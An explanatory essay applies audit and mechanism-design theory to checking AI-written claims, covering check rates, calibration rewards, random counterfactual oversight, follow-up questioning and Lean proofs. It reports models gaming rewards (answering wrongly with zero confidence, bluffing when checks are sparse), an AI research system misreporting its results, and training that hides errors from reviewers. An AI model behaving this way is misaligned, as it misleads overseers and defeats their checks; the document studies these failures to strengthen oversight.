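When an analyst's checks change how an AI model writes, the analyst faces a problem that economists have studied in tax, insurance and hiring, where people choose how to present a claim with the checker's habits in mind. In economic models of such cases, the best policy is often to concentrate checks on the claims that would benefit the claimant most if believed, which is the opposite of risk targeting.

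### Why confident claims need checking

Suppose a client pays a consultant 2 for each claim she states flatly and 1 for each claim she hedges. The consultant knows which of her claims have good evidence behind them. If a check shows that a flat claim lacked good evidence, she pays a penalty of 4. When the client checks a share *p* of the flat claims, a bluff (a flat claim without good evidence) earns 2 − 4*p* on average. A hedge earns 1, so bluffing pays if the client checks fewer than 25% of flat claims. In general,

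share of flat claims to check = (pay for a flat claim − pay for a hedged one) ÷ penalty

Checking hedged claims deters nobody in this game, even though they may be wrong more often than flat ones, because every hedge is honest. The consultant has no reason to hedge a well-supported claim, since stating it flatly earns more and carries no risk.

The payments and the penalty come from an example in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026). In the paper's version, half of the claimants have good evidence and each check costs the checker 1. If she checks 24% of the better-paid claims, everyone makes that kind of claim, and she gains an average of 0.24 per claimant. If she checks 26%, nobody bluffs and she gains 1.87. Checking more than 26% only adds to her costs.

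When there are more than two forms of claim, the client has to check a larger share of the forms she pays more for. Suppose she pays 3 for a flat claim with a footnote, and the penalty is still 4. To make hedging the best choice for weak claims, she has to check just over 25% of plain flat claims and just over 50% of footnoted ones. If she reversed those rates, a bluff would earn about 0 without a footnote and about 2 with one, so the claimant would add a footnote to every bluff.

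Das and colleagues find that when nearly all claimants have good evidence, the checker can do better by letting the few others bluff than by running enough checks to deter them.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2003) studies people who can exaggerate by degrees and lose more by telling bigger lies, for example because they risk a random audit. Almost everyone exaggerates, but a reader who expects this discounts what she reads and isn't misled on average. She does lose information at the top of the scale, where people with good evidence and people with slightly weaker evidence use the same words because no stronger wording is available. Checking their claims might reveal the difference.

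### When there are too few checks to deter anyone

Suppose 1,000 consultants make one claim each, 800 with good evidence and 200 without. The client divides her checks evenly among the flat claims, so each bluff makes the others a little safer:

| Checks available | Chance of a check if the 200 hedge | Chance of a check if the 200 bluff | What pays for a weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5% | 10% | Bluffing |
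| 225 | 28% | 22.5% | Whatever the others do |
| 300 | 37.5% | 30% | Hedging |

With 225 checks, claimants could settle into either honesty or universal bluffing. Das and colleagues judge a rule by the worst pattern claimants could settle into, so they would count 225 checks as too few. They prove that with 250 or fewer, universal bluffing can persist whatever rule the client uses, and that she should then spend every check on the best-paid form. When everyone bluffs, every claim takes that form, so she is checking a random sample of all claims, which catches some bluffs without preventing any.

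An analyst with 100 checks for 1,000 claims is in this position unless the penalty is above 10. In the model, raising the penalty never hurts the checker, because the checks make no mistakes. Das and colleagues leave unreliable checks as an open problem. The model also assumes that the checker commits to a rule in advance and that the claimants know the rule.

### Checks as a price on faking

People can also respond to checks by doing the work they would otherwise have faked. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) considers a lender that scores loan applicants. Strategic classification is the study of how people change their data to suit an automated decision rule. Research in this field usually advises the lender to give less weight to information that applicants can easily fake. The paper also lets the lender check that information.

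In their example, an applicant is one point short of approval. She can earn a credential, raise her income, or fake either her income or her assets. Approval is worth 1 to her and being caught is worth −1, so a caught fake costs her 2. Checking 5% of applicants adds 0.1 to the price of a fake, and checking 40% adds 0.8:

| How she gains the missing point | Price without checks | Price with 5% checks | Price with 40% checks |
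|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raises her income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fakes her income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fakes her assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 5% checks she fakes her assets, and with 40% checks she earns the credential. The lowest rate that stops a particular fake is

(price of the honest route − price of the fake) ÷ loss if caught

which is 20% for assets and 15% for income. The lender has to cover both. If it checked 40% of asset reports but only 5% of income reports, she would fake her income at a price of 0.4.

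An AI system can likewise add a footnote to a growth figure honestly, by finding and reading a source, or dishonestly, by attaching a plausible page it hasn't read. Checking footnotes could make the honest way the better option. But if no good source exists, checks can only push the system to hedge the figure or leave it out. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same pattern among applicants for whom approval isn't worth earning honestly, whom deterrence leads to give up rather than improve.

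They also show that a lender can check too much, because checks sometimes flag honest people. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, the rest can appear qualified only by faking their assets, and a check wrongly flags a qualified applicant 10% of the time. Checking 40% of applicants is enough to deter all the faking, and the lender then makes the right decision in 98% of cases. Checking everyone would lower that to 95%.

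A lender can achieve the same deterrence with frequent checks and light penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties. When they count that harm, more checks and lighter penalties are better.

### Giving a manipulable signal less weight

A checker who can't do more checks can rely less on the signal. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much less. One of its examples is a search engine that ranks websites by a score that the owners can inflate. The more the ranking depends on the score, the more effort owners put into inflating it. If they all inflated it equally, the search engine could subtract a fixed amount, but some owners are better at inflating it or care more about their ranking than others.

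If the search engine gives the score a weight of *w*, the score it sees is

score = true relevance + *w* × gaming ability

In the paper's numerical example, relevance and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Once the search engine has corrected for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error of its ranking is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴. The (1 − *w*)² term comes from underusing real differences in relevance, and the *w*⁴ term comes from gaming.

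| Weight on the score | Weight that the resulting data would suggest | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A search engine that studied websites before anyone gamed the score would choose a weight of 1. Once websites started gaming the score, the search engine would do no better than if it ignored the score. If it kept re-estimating the weight from new data, it could settle at 0.68, where the new estimate matches the weight already in use. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because a lower weight discourages gaming and so makes the score more informative. That weight is hard to keep, because the improved data will always seem to justify raising it to 0.74.

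If an analyst finds that footnoted claims are wrong half as often as others, and a developer uses her ratings in training, she should give footnotes somewhat less credit than her data support. In this model, when gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight is at least 79% of the weight she would settle on by repeatedly re-estimating it. The gain from committing to a lower weight can be much larger when the worst sites do the most gaming.

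### Asking for the strongest evidence

A claimant's ability to adapt can also help the checker if she lets the claimant influence what she checks. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2003) describes an employer who wants to hire a worker only if his average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but who has time to interview just one former employer. The worker wants the job whether or not he is suitable. Suppose his score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he is suitable if the two scores add up to at least 1.

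If the employer picks a job in advance and hires a worker if he scored at least 1/2 in it, she makes a mistake 1/4 of the time. Asking for both scores and checking one at random is no better, because half of workers are unsuitable, and they can report one score truthfully, inflate the other, and get hired half the time.

The employer does better by asking a worker to name his stronger job and hiring him only if he scored at least 2/3 in it. She then wrongly rejects suitable workers who scored below 2/3 in both jobs, who make up 1/18 of all workers. She also wrongly hires unsuitable workers who scored at least 2/3 in one job, who make up another 1/18 for each job. In total, she makes the wrong decision for 1/6 of workers.

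No other rule can do better with a single check. Suppose a suitable worker scored 0.7 in both jobs, and two unsuitable workers each scored 0.7 in a different job and 0.2 in the other. Each unsuitable worker can pose as the suitable one and will pass if the employer checks the job in which he scored 0.7. If she always hires the suitable worker, her chances of wrongly hiring the other two add up to at least 1. If she sometimes rejects him, that total can fall, but by no more than her chance of rejecting him. Glazer and Rubinstein sort half of all possible workers into such trios. Each trio produces at least one mistake on average, so the overall error rate is at least 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

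An analyst could similarly ask an AI system which finding best supports its recommendation, check that one, and hold it to a higher standard than a finding picked at random. This doesn't work when she wants to know whether two testimonies contradict each other, because she learns little from either one alone. Glazer and Rubinstein show that choosing at random which to check can beat any fixed rule in such cases.

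People don't follow the best rule very closely. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) had 192 participants play versions of this game with two cards numbered 1 to 9. In one version, a sender reported both cards and a receiver checked one before accepting or rejecting the hand. Senders with a bad hand reported it truthfully 19% of the time. If one of their cards was high, they usually reported that one honestly and inflated the other.

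When a sender claimed a good hand, receivers checked the higher of the two reported cards only about 65% of the time, and they earned less than they would have with the best rule. In another version, senders chose which card to reveal and showed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers earned about as much in this version as when they chose the card themselves.

### Letting the claimant set the odds

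A single check is sometimes enough to learn everything. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a firm that is hiring a programmer and can test mathematics or coding, but not both. The candidate knows his skills, *x* in mathematics and *y* in coding, and wants the firm to believe their sum is as high as possible.

The firm lets him choose the probability *p* of getting the mathematics test, and expects him to choose *p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). If his skill is 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, *p* is 75%. The firm then infers his total skill by dividing his test result by the probability of that test, which is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 for mathematics or 0.2 ÷ 0.25 for coding. Both equal 0.8, and subtracting the tested skill from that total gives the other one.

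He can't raise the average by choosing a different *p*. If he asks for even odds, the firm infers a total of 1.2 after the mathematics test and 0.4 after the coding test, and the average is still 0.8. For any *p* between 0 and 1,

*p* × (*x* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (*y* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *x* + *y*

If he rules out one of the tests, the firm credits him with nothing for that skill.

The firm in effect uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is right on average whatever the probabilities. A candidate who misjudges his own skills therefore makes the firm's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

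The method depends on the candidate caring only about the average impression he makes. Suppose he gets the job only if the firm believes his total is at least 1. An honest report of 0.8 never gets him hired, but asking for even odds gets him hired half the time. A candidate who dislikes risk, however, prefers to tell the truth.

More generally, the firm can't always learn both skills if they are worth more together than separately. Suppose a candidate with both skills is worth 10, and the firm gives nothing to anyone it catches lying. If one skill alone is worth 6, a candidate with only mathematics won't claim both as long as the chance of a coding test is at least 40%. The same applies to a candidate with only coding and the chance of a mathematics test, so testing each skill half the time deters everyone. If one skill alone is worth only 4, each test needs a probability of at least 60%,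 which is impossible when the firm can run only one test because the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

Carroll and Egorov prove that with two skills, the firm can learn both if and only if the two together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Many business recommendations don't meet this condition. For example, "Sign with this supplier" may depend on the supplier being both licensed and solvent. Either fact is worth little without the other, so an analyst should check both.

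### Whether a model knows the rule

These results are about people and companies that know how the checker will behave. A language model may have no information about the checker, but training can have a similar effect. Suppose a trainer rewards and penalizes claims as the client does and checks 10% of flat ones. Bluffs then get an average reward of 1.6 and hedges get 1, so training favors bluffs even if nothing in the model represents the 10% rate. Pham and colleagues' model learned to copy sentences this way, though nobody described the reward to it.

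Checks matter when they affect a model's training. If a developer checks 30% of a model's claims during training and an analyst later checks only 5%, the model will probably keep writing as it was trained to. This could help the analyst, since human claimants would respond to the lower rate as soon as they noticed it.

Keeping the rule secret probably helps less with models than with people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that people respond to the rate of checking they expect, which may differ from the real one. Training uses the actual rewards, so a model can learn any pattern in the checks that shows in the text. If graders check only claims that contain figures, training will reward bluffing in claims without figures.

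### Whether training acts like a penalty

The 25% threshold carries over, at least roughly, from consultants to models. A model doesn't lose money when it is penalized, as a consultant does, but training tends to favor whatever scores better on average.

A huge training penalty is a poor substitute for frequent checks, even though a developer can set the penalty to any number. A penalty of 400 would lower the threshold to 0.25%, or an average of two checks for 800 flat claims. But if a report contained 200 bluffs, there would be a 61% chance that the checks caught none of them, in which case training on that report would reward every bluff. The rewards would average out correctly only over a very large number of reports. Trainers also often score a whole answer at once, so a penalty for one bluff can discourage the sound claims around it.

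The theory may fit the developer better than the model. A developer can lose customers, read the terms of an audit and change its training in response, much as companies reworded their filings to suit investors' software. An analyst who can't influence a model's training directly might be able to write a penalty for unsupported claims into her company's contract with the developer.

### Whether the checker can commit

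A rule that deters bluffing leaves the checker with little to find. If the client in the basic game checks 30% of 800 flat claims, she does 240 checks and catches nobody, because nobody bluffs. She has to keep checking even though she could use the time for something else, because once the consultants expect her to stop, they gain by bluffing again. Frankel and Kartik's search engine has the same difficulty keeping its weight at 0.59.

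Some rules don't require a binding commitment. Glazer and Rubinstein show that there is always a best rule that the employer would be willing to follow even if she were free to change her mind. In Carroll and Egorov's example, the firm expects to learn the same total from either test, so it has no reason to depart from the agreed odds.

In other cases, a claimant can exploit a checker who hasn't committed to a rule. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller who knows which attributes of a product are good and a buyer who can inspect only one. In one equilibrium, the seller names the two best of three attributes, and the buyer inspects one of those two at random and buys if it is good. A product with one good attribute then sells half the time, rather than the third of the time it would if the buyer picked from all three. Each equilibrium of this kind exists only within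 a range of prices. At the top of the range, the buyer gains no more than she would from inspecting one of all three attributes at random.

Software can commit to a fixed rate of random checks more easily than an analyst with a deadline can. A developer can write the rate into its training program, and a company can put it in a contract. AI systems also make honest mistakes, so checks of unhedged claims will keep finding errors even if no system is bluffing, which gives the analyst a reason to continue.

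### Whether a check reveals dishonesty or only error

Lucky guesses also weaken the penalty. In the basic game, a check shows whether the consultant had good evidence, but an analyst who looks up a growth figure learns only whether it is right. If half of all bluffs turn out to be right, each check is half as likely to expose one, and the client has to check 50% of flat claims to deter bluffing, up from 25%. If guesses are wrong less than a quarter of the time, even checking every flat claim won't deter bluffing.

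The consultant also knows which of her claims are weak. Liu and Cohan found that models' hedges match their internal confidence only loosely, and a model can be confident and wrong. If a model can't distinguish its weak claims from its strong ones, a penalty for errors may make it hedge more of both, and the extra hedges wouldn't help the analyst decide what to check.

Audit theory is therefore a better guide to checking citations than to checking hedges. An analyst can open a cited page and see whether it supports the claim, but no single check can show whether the writer of an unhedged sentence was as confident as it implies. An unsupported footnote may be an honest mistake, such as an AI system confusing two sources, but the system could have avoided it by comparing the claim with the page again before citing it. Penalizing such mistakes can train the system to make that comparison. The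 checks don't have to be perfect either. With the payments and penalty of the basic game, a check that catches only 80% of unsupported footnotes raises the threshold from 25% to about 31%.

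## Keeping the signals informative

The analyst needs a model that hedges its weak claims but not its strong ones, and penalizing errors isn't enough to produce one. A developer can encourage this by rewarding the model for expressing its confidence honestly. It also helps to make checks unpredictable, ask for support that is hard to fake, and regularly test whether hedged claims are still the riskier ones.

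### Rewarding honest confidence

A *scoring rule* scores a stated probability against the outcome. The rule is *proper* if people get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. The usual example is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 60% sure and says so gets 0.16 if she is right and 0.36 if she is wrong, an average of 0.24. If she says 100%, she gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.40.

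Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this penalty into a training reward for language models:

reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating *q* = *p*.

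Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 20,000 questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the paragraphs needed for the answer was missing. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other collections:

| Training reward | Test questions | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
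|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | Similar | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| With the Brier penalty | Similar | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Right or wrong only | Other collections | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| With the Brier penalty | Other collections | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing for deciding what to check. The new reward made it moderately useful, even on unfamiliar questions, and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence only narrowed the gap from 37 points to 34. But the retrained model still had a large gap of 21 points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. It stated its confidence in percentages, so an analyst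 would have to ask for percentages in her report or find a model trained to turn them into words.

Other researchers have arrived at similar methods. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by imagining readers who each ignore answers below some confidence level, then averaging over all possible levels. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence figures. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

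If the Brier penalty is too large a part of the reward, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. When the penalty is the whole reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When the reward is one point for a correct answer minus twice the penalty, an answer with an honest confidence of *p* earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. The model then does better on those questions by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

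Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a small Qwen model on questions with missing paragraphs, using several rewards:

| Training reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
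| With the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the models stopped attempting problems and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the penalty cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but made hardly any difference on another, so a developer can't rely on one good test result to show that a reward is well weighted.

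Reports raise a further problem because the model chooses which claims to make. The average reward for an honest claim is *p*², so the model gets a higher reward for writing "The market has several competitors" than for making a useful forecast that is 70% likely to be right. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a reward for specific claims.

### Scoring claims when most go unchecked

Damani and Tan and their colleagues could score every answer because they had the right answers. Most claims in a market report go unchecked, and a developer has to decide what those earn. Suppose an analyst checks 10% of claims stated with more than 80% confidence and 50% of the rest. Here is the average reward for an honest and a dishonest way of stating two claims, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 95% chance:

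| How the developer scores claims | 60% claim, stated as 60% | 60% claim, stated as 100% | 95% claim, stated as 95% | 95% claim, stated as 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claims count as right | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Unchecked claims earn nothing | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Unchecked claims earn nothing, and checked ones earn their score divided by the chance of a check | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

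If unchecked claims count as right, the model gains by overstating its confidence in a weak claim. Checking all claims at the same rate doesn't solve this. If every claim has a 10% chance of being checked, one that is 60% likely to be right will count as right 96% of the time, so the model does best by stating 96%. If no one checks confident claims, stating 100% always earns the full reward of 1.

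If unchecked claims earn nothing, the model gains by hedging its strong claim, because hedged claims are more likely to get a check and so a chance to score. Honesty pays best for both claims only in the last row. There, the chance of a check cancels out:

chance of a check × (score ÷ chance of a check) = score

The analyst can check hedged claims more often than unhedged ones without giving the model a reason to misstate its confidence, as long as each checked claim's score is divided by the probability that the claim would be checked. Dividing by the probability of selection also makes an estimate from a weighted sample correct on average.

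The fix comes from research on *decision markets*, in which experts forecast what would happen under each of several options and a manager then picks one. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers, A and B. The market puts A's chance of finishing a project on time at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert thinks A's chance is really 70%. She earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will hire B and nobody will learn how A would have done. But if she also pushes the market's estimate for B below 70%, the manager will hire A and she will profit from her better forecast.

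Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy in such a market if the manager always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues showed that the manager can fix this by choosing at random with known probabilities and dividing each expert's score by the probability of the chosen option. If A had a 10% chance of being hired and the manager hired A, the scores for forecasts about A would be multiplied by ten.

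They also proved that every option must have some chance of being picked. A manager therefore sometimes has to hire the worse developer, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes as a source of inefficiency. The analyst is better off than the manager because when she picks a flat claim at random, she only has to check it.

The main drawback for the developer is noise. In the example, a checked flat claim earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. To tell honest scores for the 60% claim from overstated ones, a developer who checks everything needs about 200 claims stated each way (enough to make the difference twice its standard error). With 10% checks she needs about 2,300, and with 1% checks about 23,000. The number of checks stays between 200 and 230 for each way of stating the claim, so each check is nearly as useful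 when checks are rare. But training needs many more claims before the rewards average out, and a few huge scores can push the model in the wrong direction meanwhile. In decision markets, the manager's possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

### Making checks unpredictable

Dividing by the chance of a check works only if the model can't tell which claims will be checked. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme form of random checking in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital. Before each action, an AI system flips a biased coin with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the system consults a person, who can think for as long as she likes. Either way, the system does what it predicts she would have told it to do.

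One person could oversee many machines like this. At a rate of 0.001%, the analyst would check about one claim in every 100 reports. Christiano has in mind systems that predict human judgment very well, and expects that weaker ones would need to consult people regularly.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano applies the idea to training. After the system produces its outputs, people randomly select some, label them and train the system on them. The system can't predict which outputs will be selected, so it can't behave well only on those. People continue this process while the system is in use, because the cases it handles will change. Christiano considers this overkill for most systems but finds it reassuring that a very robust method exists that requires fairly few resources. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*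 (Dai, 2019) connects the same kind of training to a proposal for AI systems that only answer questions.

The analyst can announce that she randomly checks 10% of flat claims, as long as nobody knows which ones. She should keep the result of any check she made because of a claim's wording out of training, unless she knows the probability of that check and can divide the result by it. Otherwise the developer may train the model to avoid hedging when its claims are wrong.

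For example, she could use 60 of her 100 checks on hedged claims to correct the report, and the other 40 on claims chosen at random from the whole set. She would send the developer only the results of those 40. At the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, she would find about 56 errors, but the developer would learn from only 18 of them.

She might also want to hide her whole method, including what she counts as good support. There are several objections to this:

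- A model can't meet a standard that nobody has taught it. Christiano notes that people and machines need enough common understanding for the machines to know how people will judge their decisions.
- Training can reveal a hidden rule anyway.
- Outsiders can't tell whether a secret rule is sensible, or whether the checker follows it.

Neither secrecy nor random selection helps with errors that a check can't detect. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems doing safety research, warns that optimization concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. If training eliminates every mistake they catch, 5 of the first group and 45 of the second remain. The model would then make half as many mistakes, but the number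 reviewers catch would fall from 50 to 9 because most of the remaining mistakes are the kind they usually miss.

### Asking follow-up questions

A model may struggle to answer detailed questions about a claim it has made up. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questions justify accepting a claim. In their example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, asks the system for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals. If the schedule fails the requirement, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she draws another requirement.

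Asking the system to explain itself can help her decide where to look, but a good explanation doesn't count as evidence. A check counts only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the system answers. The chance that a false claim survives *n* checks is then at most

(1 − *c* × *d*)ⁿ

where *d* is the chance that a check exposes a false claim if she does it correctly, and *c* is the chance that she does it correctly.

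If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, *d* is 1%. With *c* at 90%, she needs about 330 checks to cut the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. If *d* were 50%, she would need only 6. The same arithmetic applies to follow-up questions as to random samples, so follow-up questions save work only when each one can expose a large share of possible errors.

Mathematics has some checks like that. A person can test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others by multiplying each side by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. Under their assumptions about human reliability, the five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, because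 people make more mistakes in long calculations. But splitting up the work also gives a true claim more chances to fail through human error.

They didn't test any of this on people. They did examine conversations in which one AI model questioned another, though without fixed checks of the kind their theory requires. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder:

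| Answering model | Questioning model | Question set | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA Diamond | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 73.5% |

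Claude Haiku 4.5's questioning helped on the easier set but not on the harder one, perhaps because Haiku lacked the knowledge to judge the replies. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance.

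The analyst should therefore ask questions whose answers she can verify, such as "Which table gives the 4.2%, and what does it give for 2024?" Asking "How confident are you in the growth figure?" only gets her another claim.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A report could answer many of these questions in advance by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build AI research tools that do this. Existing tools often log searches and pages opened, but these logs don't show which passage supports which claim. Rasheed and colleagues want tools to record that too, along with any disagreement between sources. They propose measuring how many of a report's claims are linked to evidence, how well that evidence supports them, how openly the report shows contradictions, and how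 much effort an audit takes.

They also offer a reason why cited pages are so often relevant without supporting the claim. Search systems for AI tools typically look for text similar in meaning to the query. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" will find papers that mention both, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it doesn't, or study something else.

Links to passages make some kinds of fakery harder. Software can search a page for a quoted sentence and catch a model that invents one. A model can still quote a real sentence that doesn't support the claim. A person or another model has to catch that, but having the quotation makes the check quicker. If a quotation cuts the time needed to compare a claim with its source from 5 minutes to 1, the analyst can compare 60 claims an hour instead of 12.

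Links can also expose a claim that doesn't match the original goal. Rasheed and colleagues describe an AI research system whose goal was to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. In its experiment, both accuracy and computation increased. The system's paper still reported "improved training efficiency", with accuracy as the main evidence. A reader who followed a link from that phrase to the computation measurements would have seen that they had risen. The proposal is a position paper, though, and doesn't show how much time such links save readers.

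### Machine-checked proofs

A proof that a computer can check is the hardest kind of support to fake. Mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and software then verifies every step. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that users have to trust only a small core program and can export proofs to check them independently. No mathematician can personally verify every result she relies on, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a way around this limit.

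On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with checkable proof code. Someone has to read the proofs in the remaining 400 or so.

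With proof code, readers also don't need to know how often the model failed. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems. If it had written a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the 3,600 or so on which it reported no progress, there would be about 180 wrong proofs to weed out. A reader without proof code has to worry about that, but a proof that passes Lean is correct however many other attempts failed. When OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. That number would help readers judge the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are right.

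Lean also leaves other things unchecked, most importantly whether the theorem in the code is the one described in the paper. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the author declares both as natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on the page can mean something different in code. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the original claim. A mathematician still has to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

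Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important, whether the paper credits the right people, or whether what it says in ordinary prose about earlier work is true. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in the August proofs.

A market report contains some calculations, though most of it isn't mathematics. If it states that sales grew 4.2%, from $250 million to $260.5 million, software can confirm the percentage, but the analyst would still have to check the two sales figures.

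### Watching for decay

Even with these precautions, hedges may gradually stop being a sign of error, so the analyst should keep checking some hedged claims at random. Suppose that training has removed half the hedges from wrong answers, as in the earlier example, so that 47% of hedged answers are wrong instead of 64%. She needs to check about 50 hedged answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. At the old rate she would expect 32 of them to be wrong, so she could treat 26 or fewer as a sign that the rate has fallen. If the rate had not changed, this rule would give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

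Smaller changes are much harder to detect:

| Hedges lost from wrong answers | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Checks of hedged answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 57% | about 300 |
| Half | 47% | about 50 |
| Three-quarters | 31% | about 13 |

These numbers hold only if she knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from an equally large sample, she needs about 105 checks before the change and 105 after it to detect a fall to 47%. At 10 random checks of hedged answers per monthly report, even 50 checks would take five months, and the developer may have released a new model by then. Companies that use the same model could detect a fall sooner by pooling their results.

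A lower error rate among hedged answers may also mean that the model has improved. If a better model makes half as many errors of every kind, 32% of its hedged answers and 20% of its unhedged ones will be wrong, and hedges will be as useful as before for choosing what to check. The analyst therefore needs to check unhedged answers too. When hedges decay as in the example, the gap between the two error rates shrinks from 24 points to 3. Detecting that change takes about 70 checks of hedged answers and 70 of unhedged ones.

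If she tests each month's checks separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, she has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhang and colleagues' review method avoids this problem with a running measure of evidence, which she can adapt. She sets the measure to 1 when a new model comes out. For each hedged answer she checks, she multiplies the measure by 0.53/0.36 if the answer is right and by 0.47/0.64 if it is wrong. Each ratio is the probability of that result at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one. She raises the alarm if the measure ever reaches 20.

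The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% no matter how often she looks, as with the imaginary gamblers in the financial audits. If the error rate has fallen to 47%, she will need a little over 50 checks on average to reach 20.
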